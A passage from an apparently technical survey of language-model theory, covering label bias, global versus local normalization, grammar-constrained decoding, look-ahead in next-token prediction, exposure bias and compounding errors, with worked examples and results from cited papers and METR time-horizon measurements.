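then reproduce the global model exactly, and each still depends on just two words. If every name keeps about a third of the probability, Ou's global model turns into a local one that gives "likes" a probability of about 0.0026 after "Alice" and "like" about 0.0012 after "Tom".

This conversion fails in the tagging example because the sum over continuations depends on whether the next letter is c or e, which the model hasn't read yet. Text without a separate input doesn't have this problem. The "likes tea" example does show that two models with the same features can generalize differently from the same data. But neither test sentence occurs in the training data, so maximum-likelihood training of the global model, if run to completion, would push the probabilities of both towards zero. The preference for "Alice likes tea" therefore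 depends on training stopping earlier or on something limiting the scores.

### Bias from imperfect search

Two models that can express the same distributions may still behave differently under beam search. *An Empirical Investigation of Global and Local Normalization* (Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2019) describes a second source of label bias, which can appear even when the model sees all of its input.

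Suppose a beam of two holds one right and one wrong prefix, each with a probability of 0.01. The wrong prefix has two likely continuations, each with a probability of 0.45, and the right one has three, each with a probability of 0.30. The extended sequences have probabilities of 0.0045 and 0.003 respectively, so the beam keeps both continuations of the wrong prefix and permanently drops the right one. Under local normalization, the probabilities of the wrong prefix's continuations must add up to its full 0.01. A global model can give all of them low scores, which would remove the wrong prefix from the beam. A search that examined every sequence would also avoid the problem.

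Goyal and colleagues trained global and local models using a smoothed version of beam search, so that the models could adapt to the search. Their first task was supertagging, which assigns each word one of 1,284 detailed grammatical labels. When the models saw only the sentence so far, the best global model labelled 85.50% of words correctly and the best local one 83.9%. When they saw the full sentence, the figures were 93.73% and 93.76%. As in speech recognition, most of the improvement came from seeing the rest of the input, and global normalization added nothing once the models could see it.

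When Goyal and colleagues tested translation from German to English, the result depended on how training began. They measured quality in BLEU, which counts the overlap with a human translation. Starting from an ordinary trained model, the local version scored 29.28 and the global version 26.24. Starting from a model trained to keep its local normalizers close to one, so that its raw scores were already nearly probabilities, the local version scored 27.71 and the global version 29.27. They conclude that global models are more effective when the search is inexact and the space of outputs is large. They did find this with the second starting point, where the global version did better on both short and long sentences. But the best local and the best global model differ by only 0.01, so the experiment doesn't show that a developer who can choose the starting point would gain anything from global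 normalization.

They also ran beam search on the raw, unnormalized scores of the ordinary translation model, and its BLEU score fell from 27.62 to 4.30. Training under local normalization never penalizes a constant added to all the scores at one step. In this model, the logarithm of the local normalizer varied widely, with a mean of about 26 and a variance of 129 on held-out data. Removing the softmax from a trained language model therefore doesn't make its raw scores useful for judging whole sequences.

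### Grammar-constrained decoding

A problem closely related to label bias affects language models in everyday use. Programs that call a language model often need its output in a strict format, such as a query in the database language SQL. Grammar-constrained decoding guarantees that format. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes a version in which a parser reads the text so far and returns the tokens that the grammar allows next. The decoder sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. This step, called masking, needs no retraining and works with greedy decoding, beam search or sampling.

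The parser checks only whether a valid ending is still possible, not how likely one is. Suppose token A has a probability of 0.9, but only 1% of the texts the model would write after A are valid. Token B has a probability of 0.1 and always leads to a valid text. The grammar allows both, so masking leaves A at 0.9. If we instead let the model write freely and kept only the valid texts, 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 of all texts would begin with A and be valid, while 0.1 would begin with B and be valid. Among the valid texts, B has a probability of 0.1/0.109, or about 0.92. Masking therefore picks A about eleven times as often as it should, and then forces the model into endings it would almost never have written.

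Here the grammar serves as the late evidence. Each time the decoder removes invalid tokens, it rescales the probabilities of the rest, so the probability of the path through A isn't reduced to reflect the 99% of its continuations that the grammar rules out. Even if the language model's own probabilities are good, applying the grammar one step at a time distorts the result because those probabilities don't take the grammar into account.

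*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect with strings of five binary digits. Its grammar allows all 16 strings that begin with 1, but only one that begins with 0, which is 00000. A model that gives all strings equal probability should produce each of the 17 valid strings 1/17 of the time. Under masking, it produces 00000 half the time, because the first digit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, and after a 0 the only valid continuation is 0000.

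They derive the exact correction from Bayes' rule. The decoder should multiply the probability of each token by the chance that the model, continuing freely from there, would end with a valid text:

$$p(v \mid \text{prefix, valid}) \; \propto \; p(v \mid \text{prefix}) \times P(\text{valid ending} \mid \text{prefix}, v)$$

In the example, the factor is 0.01 for A and 1 for B. Its logarithm is a look-ahead value that gives no weight to invalid endings. The corrected probabilities still sum to one at every step, so the remedy for this bias is also a locally normalized model, but one that uses better information about what follows. Computing the factor exactly would require summing the probabilities of all valid continuations, which is infeasible for a real model. Recent methods differ mainly in how they avoid this computation.

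The simplest exact method is rejection sampling, which samples from the model without constraints and discards invalid texts. In the example, it would discard 89% of the texts. The method from *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park and colleagues, 2024), as Özgü and colleagues describe it, records invalid prefixes and shifts later samples away from them, so its samples approach the right distribution as more are drawn. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) also records invalid prefixes and removes their probability from later attempts, but its samples follow that distribution exactly from the start. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) targets the same distribution with a Markov chain method.

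All of these need extra work for each request. Özgü and colleagues instead train a small add-on, called SHIM, once per grammar. They let the language model write 1,000 texts freely, label each as valid or invalid, and fit a simple classifier that predicts validity from the candidate token and the parser's current state. During decoding, the classifier's prediction serves as the correction factor.

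Özgü and colleagues tested SHIM with the open model Mistral 7B on 14 small grammars for logical formulas. They measured distortion by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It averaged about 0.16 under masking and about 0.04 with SHIM, which never took more than 1.25 times as long as masking. The distortion from masking ranged from 0.006 on one grammar to 0.522 on another, so masking is sometimes nearly harmless. Park and colleagues' method did worse than masking on most of the grammars, but Özgü and colleagues had limited it to 100 samples per grammar because it was so slow. On a full SQL grammar, it needed about 84 minutes for a single sample. SHIM's results on SQL were mixed, and for one of the four test queries, plain masking stayed closest to the model's distribution.

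A low divergence means that the output is faithful to the language model, but a query may still retrieve the wrong data. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead keeps the masking and retrains the language model under it, rewarding complete outputs and penalizing the model for drifting too far from the original. In the example, if texts that begin with A received lower rewards, training would lower the probability of A itself, and the decoder would no longer need to correct for what comes after.

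## Whether next-token models can express whole-sequence judgements

The exact correction for grammar-constrained decoding builds a judgement about the whole text into next-token probabilities, and the same method works for any judgement about finite texts. It is less clear whether a language model can use this method. The right next-token probabilities may exist but take too long to compute, and even a model that could compute them may never learn to do so.

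### Converting a global model into a local one

Suppose we have a probability for every complete text up to some maximum length. To find the probability of a token following a given prefix, we add up the probabilities of all texts that begin with the prefix and that token, then divide by the total for all texts that begin with the prefix. In the earlier example with four sequences, global normalization gave ba a probability of 0.76 and bb 0.04. The first token is therefore b with probability 0.80, and a follows b with probability 0.76/0.80, or 0.95. Multiplying 0.80 by 0.95 gives 0.76, the original probability of ba. By the chain rule this always works, so next-token probabilities can represent any distribution over finite texts. The local taggers in the theorem on label bias failed to represent some distributions only because they lacked access to the rest of their input.

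Blondel and colleagues carry out the conversion on scores instead of probabilities. Write *s* for the immediate score of a token, which a global model adds up along the sequence, and *q* for the logit that a local model needs in order to match it. Then

$$q(\text{prefix}, v) = s(\text{prefix}, v) + V(\text{prefix} + v)$$

$$V(\text{prefix}) = \log \sum_{u} e^{q(\text{prefix}, u)}$$

Here *V* is the look-ahead value, which the first equation takes at the prefix formed by adding token *v*. The token that ends the text gets no look-ahead term because nothing follows it. The calculation therefore starts at the end of the text and works backwards.

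In the four-sequence example, the second token is the last, so its scores need no correction. The first token's scores change as follows.

| First token | Immediate score | Look-ahead value | Corrected score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | log(*e*⁰ + *e*⁰) = 0.69 | 1.69 | 0.20 |
| b | 0 | log(*e*³ + *e*⁰) = 3.05 | 3.05 | 0.80 |

An ordinary softmax over 1.69 and 3.05 gives b a probability of 0.80, the same as under global normalization. Its normalizer is 26.52, which equals the sum over all four sequences. The look-ahead value works like a softened maximum. The best continuation of b scores 3, and the other one raises the value slightly to 3.05.

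The correction also handles the penalty that local normalization ignored. If we subtract 10 from both scores after b, the penalty still cancels at the second step. But the look-ahead value of b falls from 3.05 to −6.95, so the probability of choosing b at the first step drops to about 0.0002, the same as in the global model. Premise 2 of the argument against next-token normalization, that later evidence can't lower the probability of a prefix, remains true, but the right look-ahead values already account for everything that could follow.

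The judgement doesn't have to be a sum of token scores. Blondel and colleagues point out that we can put the entire score on the last token and give all the others zero, so that every earlier logit consists only of look-ahead. For example, if the energy function is the proof checker Lean, the look-ahead value of a prefix is the logarithm of the number of valid proofs, up to the maximum length, that begin with it. A next-token model with these logits would never write an invalid proof, but no one has a fast way to count valid proofs.

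The conversion takes little computation in only one direction. To turn a next-token model's logits into immediate scores, we subtract the look-ahead value of each new prefix. The number of operations is about the vocabulary size times the number of tokens in the text. Converting a global model to a local one requires summing over all possible continuations, which takes as much computation as the global normalizer.

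### Learning the look-ahead from data

Training can avoid computing this sum. Blondel and colleagues prove an "equivalence of minima": the best next-token model and the best energy-based model have the same average loss on any data, and the best next-token logits equal the best global scores plus the look-ahead values. This holds because the data already reflect whatever look-ahead went into writing them. If 80% of texts begin with b because b leads to good continuations, a model trained by teacher forcing can learn the 0.80 from how often b comes first, without evaluating the continuations. Reinforcement learning after pretraining has to fit a next-token model to a global score without such examples.

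The experiments testing the theorem used pairs of very small transformers, one local and one energy-based. The local model saw only the prefix, while the energy-based one saw the whole sequence. Sequences were either eight tokens long with a vocabulary of four, or four tokens long with a vocabulary of eight. This gave at most 65,536 possible sequences, few enough to compute the global normalizer exactly. Both kinds of model reached the same minimum, and their losses stayed close throughout training. The local models were slightly less sensitive to the learning rate. These results confirm the algebra, but a network with 76,609 parameters can nearly memorize so few sequences. The experiments therefore can't show what happens when the possible continuations far outnumber the network's parameters.

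The theorem also assumes that both models can represent any function whatever. For real networks, Blondel and colleagues give a bound. If no logit differs from its ideal value by more than *ε* after any prefix, then for texts of at most *T* tokens

$$\text{KL}(\text{local model}, \text{global model}) \le 2T\varepsilon$$

Each step adds at most 2*ε* to the divergence, so the bound grows with the length of the text. With 1,000 tokens and errors of up to 0.01, it allows a divergence of 20, enough for the two models' probabilities for a typical text to differ by a factor of several hundred million. The bound is very loose for errors this small, because the divergence at each step shrinks with the square of the error, and a sharper calculation gives at most 0.05. The errors must also be small after every possible prefix, including prefixes that never appear in the training data, and this condition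 is harder to meet.

An energy-based model can score a complete text, whereas a next-token model has to score the next token and also estimate the combined value of every possible continuation, using only the preceding tokens. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't settle how much harder this is to learn. Dai and Du also think many distributions are simpler to represent as energies, although sampling from them takes much more computation.

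### Easy to check, hard to predict

For some judgements, the estimate that a next-token model needs is almost certainly out of reach. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* with the satisfiability problem, which asks for values of true-or-false variables that make a logical formula true. One of their formulas is

$$(A_1 \text{ or not } A_2 \text{ or } A_3) \text{ and } (A_1 \text{ or not } A_4)$$

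The assignment 1101, which makes every variable true except the third, satisfies the formula because A₁ makes both brackets true. Checking an assignment takes one pass through the formula, however many variables there are.

Lin and colleagues define a distribution over texts that consist of a formula followed by a satisfying assignment. A text with a wrong assignment has probability zero, and all correct assignments for the same formula are equally likely. A short program can compute the unnormalized score of any complete text by checking the assignment.

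A next-token model, however, has to give a probability for the first digit as soon as it has read the formula. In this example, 11 of the 16 possible assignments satisfy the formula, and 8 of those begin with 1, so the right probability for 1 is 8/11, or about 0.73. With 100 variables there are about 10<sup>30</sup> assignments. Even deciding whether the probability is above zero requires finding out whether any assignment that begins with 1 satisfies the formula.

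Deciding whether a correct assignment can begin with a given digit is as hard as satisfiability. For any formula *F*, we can construct a new formula by putting a new variable before those of *F*. The new formula is true either when all the variables are 0 or when the new variable is 1 and *F* is true. The first case guarantees that at least one correct assignment exists. The first digit can be 1 exactly when *F* is satisfiable, so a model that could determine whether the first digit has a positive probability of being 1 could also determine whether *F* is satisfiable. The proof by Lin and colleagues uses a formula with these properties.

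Computer scientists widely believe that no fast method solves every satisfiability problem, even with a reasonably small table of precomputed hints. A trained model's parameters are such a table. If they are right, no next-token model can match the distribution, however much data or training it gets, unless its size or computing time grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the text. A model without that growth can't approximate the probabilities to within a constant factor either. And because a softmax gives every text some probability, such a model must rank some invalid text at least as high as a valid one.

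So the probability of a text under a next-token model can't reproduce some judgements that a simple energy function always gets right. This is good evidence that low probability is an unreliable sign of error, but not that models can't register mistakes in other senses. A next-token model can read the formula and the finished assignment and then write "valid" or "invalid", which is easy to compute because it only requires checking the assignment against the formula. The model can therefore report an error that the probability of its text doesn't reflect.

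The energy function doesn't solve the problem either, because sampling from it still requires finding a satisfying assignment. The theorem also concerns only the hardest cases as texts grow longer, and Lin and colleagues don't know whether most sets of texts that are easy to check cause the same difficulty. In their pilot experiments, energy-based models predicted held-out text worse than comparable next-token models. They suspect several causes, including the training method, which avoids the global normalizer but uses the data less efficiently.

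Some models can sum over all futures quickly. A conditional random field does it with running totals, and *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) gives another method. It starts from a program that turns random bit strings into texts and preserves their order, so that numerically later bit strings give alphabetically later texts. The bit strings that produce texts with a given prefix therefore form one unbroken block. Two binary searches find the ends of the block, and its length gives the prefix's probability without listing the texts. Dividing the probability of the prefix plus one more token by the probability of the prefix gives that token's next-token probability with exact look-ahead.

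Conversely, even when a model computes each next-token probability efficiently, some questions about whole texts can be computationally hard. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) studies such models, for which it can be hard to find the most probable complete text or to sample exactly under a condition on the whole text.

### Reasoning before the answer

The order in which a model writes a text can determine whether the text is easy or hard to produce. In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) give the example "The prime factors of 49990139543 are ...". A program can easily produce sentences like this by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A model that writes from left to right and is given the product has to factor it, and nobody knows a fast way to factor large numbers.

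In one construction by Lin and colleagues, a next-token model writes hidden reasoning before its visible text. It can first write an assignment and then a formula that the assignment satisfies, so the visible formula is always satisfiable. Under the same assumption as before, an energy function of reasonable size and speed can't separate satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones. In this respect, next-token models with hidden reasoning are more powerful than energy-based models without it.

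Hidden text before the answer lets the model express more distributions, but it makes the probability of the visible text hard to compute, because that probability is now a sum over all the hidden texts that could have led to it. Hidden text after the answer doesn't let the model express more, because deleting it leaves a distribution that an ordinary next-token model could already express.

When a user supplies the formula, the model can't start from the assignment and has to search for one. *PENCIL* (2025) proves that a next-token process can imitate any Turing machine, the standard idealized computer, by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. Reasoning can therefore carry out any search, but it needs one token per step, and a hard formula with 100 variables could take astronomically many steps.

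Checking, by contrast, may need only a short stretch of reasoning. A model can draft an assignment, go through the brackets, find one that fails and try another assignment before it gives its final answer. If it does the same check after the final answer, it can only report the error.

### A planning task that training fails to solve

Training fails to teach next-token models some kinds of look-ahead that they can express and that take little compute. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) built a task that shows this in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. They accept that the chain rule lets next-token models represent any distribution, but argue that teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning to predict the next token well. They set aside the common complaint that small errors compound as a model writes, because it assumes the model has already learned to do this.

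In this task, the model must write the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a goal node. Several separate paths lead outwards from the centre, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The prompt lists all the connections in random order, followed by the start node at the centre and the goal. Working forwards, the model must follow every path to see which one reaches the goal, but working backwards from the goal is much easier because only one node leads to each node along the way.

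During training, teacher forcing gives the model the correct path so far. After the first node beyond the centre, the model can find each later node by looking up the previous one in the list of connections. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. The cheat works for every node except the first, the only one that requires planning. Once the model has learned the cheat, the later nodes provide no further training signal, and it has to learn the whole backward search from the first node alone. If the search takes five steps, with ten candidate operations for each, there are 100,000 combinations. A single wrong operation usually spoils the answer, so a nearly correct search usually doesn't lower the loss.

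They trained three kinds of model on up to 200,000 graphs: a small transformer, the larger pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba, a recurrent network. All three eventually fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they found the right path about as often as random guessing would, or one time in five when there were five paths. When the researchers gave the models a random first node, the models almost always followed the path from that node to its end, even when it led to the wrong node and the prompt named the right one.

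The first node on the right path should have a high look-ahead value, and all the others a value of minus infinity. The models didn't learn this, but two changes to the training showed that they could. In one, they wrote the path backwards from the goal, and even models trained from scratch then solved the task with the same softmax and teacher forcing. Bachmann and Nagarajan describe the reversed path as a chain of thought that the original task left out. In the other, meaningless tokens replaced the correct path in the input, which made the cheat impossible. Most models then failed to fit even the training data, but on some of the easier graphs they learned to solve the task.

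*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) shows that models can learn the task with teacher forcing in other setups. Blondel and colleagues take this as support for their view that the objective is sound but its minimum is hard to reach. The experiments fit that view, because a model that guesses among five first nodes has an average loss of log 5, or about 1.6, on that token, which a model that planned would avoid. But Bachmann and Nagarajan also have a point, because standard training on a simple task stopped far from the minimum. They designed the task to provoke this failure, and they only conjecture that it affects ordinary text, such as stories whose writer must plan the backstory before the opening conflict.

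### What a true minimum would guarantee

Cao and Vempala consider a test that reads a prefix from the data and the next *k* tokens, and flags continuations that break some rule, for example by including a wrong step in a calculation. The test's advantage is the difference between how often it flags the model's continuations and how often it flags the real ones. They prove that if training does minimize next-token loss over recurrent networks of a suitable size, no test below a given size and running time has an advantage greater than *ε*. The network's size grows only polynomially with *k*, 1/*ε* and the size of the test, and doesn't depend on document length.

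The proof shows how a loss on single tokens can reward look-ahead. Suppose a test distinguishes the model's output from real text with advantage *α*. We can then build a better model by multiplying the probability of every continuation the test flags by *e*<sup>−*α*</sup> and renormalizing over all continuations of *k* tokens. This lowers the average next-token loss by at least *α*²/4*k*. If a slightly larger network can't lower the loss by that much, no such test exists, and the trainer can establish this without knowing what the test would be.

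The improved model gets its look-ahead by going through every possible continuation of *k* tokens, so the bound on its running time is enormous:

$$\tau \cdot (k\,2^k)^{O(k/\varepsilon^2)}$$

Here *τ* is the running time of the test. For a window of 10 tokens and *ε* = 0.1, the second factor is about 10<sup>4000</sup> if the unspecified constant in the exponent is one. Cao and Vempala think that exponential time is unavoidable for some data, such as numbers followed by their prime factors, but that more structured data may allow shortcuts.

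This theorem is consistent with the results on star-shaped graphs. A small program can check a path, so a large enough network that minimized the loss would almost always write correct paths. But the theorem does not show that gradient descent, the usual training method, would find that network. It also starts each window from a prefix in the data, so it gives no guarantee about what the model does after it has written a long text of its own.

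When a network can't fit the data exactly, next-token training may also fail to select the best model of its kind. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) proves that the ratio between the selected model's error and the best model's error can grow in proportion to the length of the sequence, and that avoiding this requires a different training objective. But it also proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can do much better for a simple class of linear next-token models, so even for these models, a better objective may exist but take too much computation to use.

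### Training models to look ahead

Researchers can also change the training so that look-ahead is easier to learn, as Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) do in *Thinking into the Future*. At chosen points, their transformer feeds its internal state back into itself several times before writing the next token. They train these extra states to predict the next several tokens, and each state can draw on all the others. The model then uses the first state to choose the next token, still with a softmax.

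They illustrate the idea with a four-by-four Sudoku. The first empty cell could hold a 1 or a 3. A later cell can only hold a 3, so the first must hold a 1. A model that fills the first cell without looking ahead has to guess between 1 and 3.

To test whether extra computation alone would help, they also trained models with pause tokens, which give the network more steps without requiring it to predict further ahead. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved. ProsQA is a set of logical reasoning questions.

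| Task | Standard training | Pause tokens | Latent look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 4 × 4 | 78.0 | 86.0 | 93.5 |
| Sudoku, 9 × 9 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 35.5 |
| ProsQA | 80.5 | 82.5 | 91.8 |
| Maze | 18.5 | 19.5 | 21.5 |

On the full-size Sudoku, pause tokens made no difference while look-ahead training nearly tripled the score, so the gain there came from learning to predict further ahead. The improvement on mazes was small. The model still failed on almost two thirds of the full-size Sudokus, although a short program can check a finished grid instantly.

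## Exposure bias and the compounding of errors

Cao and Vempala's guarantee covers what a model generates directly after a prefix from the data. In use, a model soon continues text it generated itself. If it makes a mistake at the tenth token, every later prediction follows a prefix that may resemble nothing in its training data. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias.

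Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, warned that the mismatch between training and generation can make errors build up quickly along a sequence. Their remedy starts with teacher forcing and gradually replaces the true previous tokens with ones the network generated. Ranzato and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, defined exposure bias. Their network generates whole sequences from its own predictions and learns from a score for the result, so it is "trained as it is tested".

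A model whose next-token probabilities were exactly right after every prefix would have no exposure bias, because the prefixes it generated would follow the same distribution as the ones it trained on. Exposure bias can therefore only magnify errors that a model already makes.

### How it differs from label bias

Exposure bias and label bias both concern early mistakes that do lasting damage, but they have different causes and remedies.

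| | Label bias | Exposure bias |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Local normalization in a model that sees only part of its input | Training only on prefixes from the data |
| When it does harm | Later input contradicts an early choice | The model's own prefix is unlike those in training |
| Remedy | Global normalization, or access to the whole input | Training on the model's own output |

A globally normalized model can have exposure bias. Every locally normalized model has a global equivalent, so if a local model makes errors when it continues its own prefixes, its global equivalent makes the same errors. Training a local model on its own output can reduce exposure bias without removing the softmax.

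### Errors that grow with the square of the length

The standard analysis comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act from recordings of an expert, such as a person steering a car. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the program to predict the expert's next action in each recorded situation. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) show in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* that teacher forcing is behaviour cloning with a particular loss. The human writer is the expert, the prefix is the situation and the next token is the action.

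Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the cost of errors under behaviour cloning can grow with the square of the length of the task. Take an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, and let *ε<sub>t</sub>* be the chance that the program errs at step *t* when all earlier steps were the expert's. Until its first mistake, the program is in the same situation as the expert would be, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step *t* is at most *ε<sub>t</sub>*. After that the program is in unfamiliar territory, and in the worst case it gets all the remaining steps wrong. With *T* steps and an average error rate of *ε*, the expected number of mistakes is at most

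$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t \,(T - t + 1) \;\le\; T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2 \varepsilon$$

For example, a program with an error rate of 0.0001 at every step averages 0.1 mistakes per 1,000 steps when it follows the expert's prefixes. If it can never recover from a mistake, it averages about 48 when it follows its own prefixes. The bound is 100.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that quadratic growth can occur, and give a formula from an earlier example in sequence prediction. The formula applies to a text that repeats one binary digit and a model that copies the previous digit but flips it 1% of the time. The model averages one mistake per 100 digits when it predicts from true prefixes. When it predicts from its own output, one flip makes every later digit wrong until the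 next flip, and it averages about 29 mistakes over 100 digits.

Nothing in these examples corrects the program after a mistake. Ross and colleagues also prove a bound of *uTε*, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total error if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert could recover within a few steps, *u* is small and the total error grows only in proportion to length. But *ε* is now the error rate in situations that the program itself gets into, which behaviour cloning never measures. Blondel and colleagues' bound in the previous section is linear in length for a similar reason, because it requires small errors after every possible prefix.

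To lower the error rate in those situations, Ross and colleagues propose an algorithm called DAgger. They run the program, record what the expert would have done in each situation the program reached, add these answers to the training data and retrain. They tested DAgger on two video games and on handwriting recognition. On the handwriting task, it was competitive with the best methods of the time, although the program chose each letter greedily in a single pass.

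### A bound that does not depend on length

For years, researchers took the quadratic bound to mean that imitating recordings is inherently worse than learning with an expert at hand. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this depends on the loss and on how the program uses its parameters. Suppose each complete text earns a total reward between 0 and *R*, and training picks the best of |Π| candidate models by their log-loss on *n* texts. Then, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the model's average reward falls short of the expert's by at most

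$$\frac{8R \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The formula does not include the length of the text. With ten million candidates and 100,000 texts, the shortfall is at most about 0.16% of *R* at 95% confidence, whether the texts have 100 tokens or 10,000. Real networks have far more possible settings, so the formula is a better guide to how the error scales than to its actual size.

The proof is about whole texts, with the expert and the model choosing tokens side by side. Their texts are identical until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whether the expert or the model writes the prefix. Log-loss helps because its sum over the tokens of a text is the negative log-probability of the whole text. Minimizing it keeps the model's distribution over whole texts close to the expert's, and the harm from a disagreement is at most *R* however early it comes.

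The result requires the total reward to stay bounded as texts get longer, as it does for a mathematics problem with one right answer. If every token can earn a reward, *R* and the bound grow with length, but only linearly. The model must also use the same parameters at every position, as transformers do. With separate parameters for each step, the quadratic growth returns.

The formula above also assumes a deterministic expert, whereas people continue the same text in many different ways. For a random expert, Foster and colleagues prove a bound that still doesn't depend on length when the total reward is bounded, but the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of texts. Cutting the error tenfold can therefore take a hundred times as much data instead of ten times.

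The condition least likely to hold for language models is that one of the candidates matches the expert exactly. If none does, some error per step remains however much data there is, and in general its effect can again grow with length. The satisfiability formulas in the previous section are an extreme case, since no next-token model of reasonable size can match their distribution. Errors may therefore still compound in practice, but the theorem shows that teacher forcing alone doesn't make them do so. Some other shortcoming, such as a network that is too weak, has to contribute.

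Foster and colleagues tested this by having networks imitate other networks of the same design, so an exact match was possible. In a walking simulation and an Atari game, longer episodes did not make the imitation noticeably worse. In a task closer to language, where the network had to close a series of brackets in the right order, errors did increase with length. They attribute this to the expert network, which needed larger weights to handle longer strings and was therefore harder to learn. This explanation is consistent with the theorem, but ordinary text may also become harder to continue as it gets longer.

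### Measuring the growth in GPT-2

Arora and colleagues measured how much a language model's errors accumulate. They compared it with a reference model that stands in for the human writer. The error at each step is the expected log of the ratio between the reference's probability for the next token and the model's. Let *ε* be the average error after real prefixes, and let *R(l)* now be the total error over *l* tokens when the model writes the prefix itself. The excess accumulated error is

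$$\frac{R(l) - l\varepsilon}{l\varepsilon} \times 100\%$$

It is 0% if the model does as well on its own text as on real text, and 100% if its error is twice as large on its own text.

The smallest version of GPT-2 continued 20,000 Wikipedia passages, up to a length of 512 tokens. The excess error was 61% with greedy decoding, 70% with beam search, 39% with plain sampling, and 25% with sampling at a temperature of 1.2. The model and its error on real prefixes were the same in every case, so the differences come from the prefixes that each method produced. With greedy decoding, the model repeated one sentence about a naval blockade over and over.

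Arora and colleagues say the total error grows nearly quadratically, but the growth is modest. Over 512 tokens, the quadratic bound allows a total of up to 512 times *lε*, whereas an excess of 70% makes it 1.7 times *lε*. The reference model was also a version of GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia by teacher forcing, so its own predictions may be poor after strange prefixes.

A text can have low excess error and still be false. Sampling at a temperature of 1.2 had the lowest excess error, but in the example Arora and colleagues print for it, General Grant is arrested at the "Battle of Camp Amish". Perplexity, the standard measure of a language model's quality, almost entirely fails to capture the accumulation of errors because it is calculated on real prefixes. Its logarithm had a correlation of 0.9997 with *ε* but only 0.40 with the error per token on the model's own text.

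### The chance of never making a mistake

The best-known version of the compounding argument comes from the computer scientist Yann LeCun. As Miranda sets it out, each token has a probability *ε* of leaving the set of correct answers, and a text that has left it can't return. The probability that a text of *n* tokens is still correct is then

$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

With *ε* = 0.01, this is 37% at 100 tokens and about 0.004% at 1,000. Miranda accepts the algebra but disputes the assumptions that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent and that they can't be corrected.

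The last of these matters most. Suppose the same model, whenever it is in error, has a probability *r* = 0.2 of recovering at each step, for example by noticing a wrong product and calculating it again. Over a long text, the share of steps that it spends in error settles at

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + r} = \frac{0.01}{0.21} \approx 5\%$$

This model has a 95% probability of being on course at the thousandth token. The probability that it has made no mistakes is still 0.004%, but a proof with a corrected slip in the middle can be a good proof. The recovery probability of 0.2 is invented, and the outcome depends heavily on it. If it were 0.001, the model would spend 91% of its steps in error. How often real models recover is therefore an empirical question, but the formula assumes that they never do.

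The other two assumptions are also doubtful. Many tokens are nearly automatic, and mistakes are likely to cluster at the difficult steps. Miranda cites evidence that performance collapses as problems require combining more steps, not simply as the text gets longer.

The formula also does not involve normalization. It applies equally to a person who types one word after another without going back. It does not apply to an energy-based model judging a finished text, because judging does not require committing to one word after another, but a next-token model can also read and judge a finished text.

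### Evidence from long tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provides a rough check on the argument. It records how long skilled people take to complete various tasks, mostly in software, and estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models have kept getting better at work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), horizons on METR's original chart doubled every four months, and some abilities are still growing exponentially on the updated chart, which adds much longer tasks.

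Suppose an agent writes 10,000 tokens during a one-hour task. If each token had the same chance of a fatal error, a 50% success rate would require that chance to be about 7 in 100,000. Either fatal errors are extremely rare or models recover from many of their mistakes. Miranda hypothesizes that the leading companies have lowered *ε* through better data, more computing power and more training, until the typical distance between errors exceeded the length of the tasks people need. The growth in time horizons is consistent with this hypothesis, but also with a rise in the recovery rate.

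How success declines with length could help tell these apart. With a constant rate of fatal errors, the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time would be about a third of its 50% horizon. METR's earlier paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found about a fifth. Success therefore starts to fall at shorter lengths than it would with a constant rate, and then falls more slowly. Recovery on longer tasks could produce this pattern, but so could differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. In a note on the limitations of its method, METR (2026) also notes that it derives both horizons from one two-parameter curve, so they aren't independent measurements.

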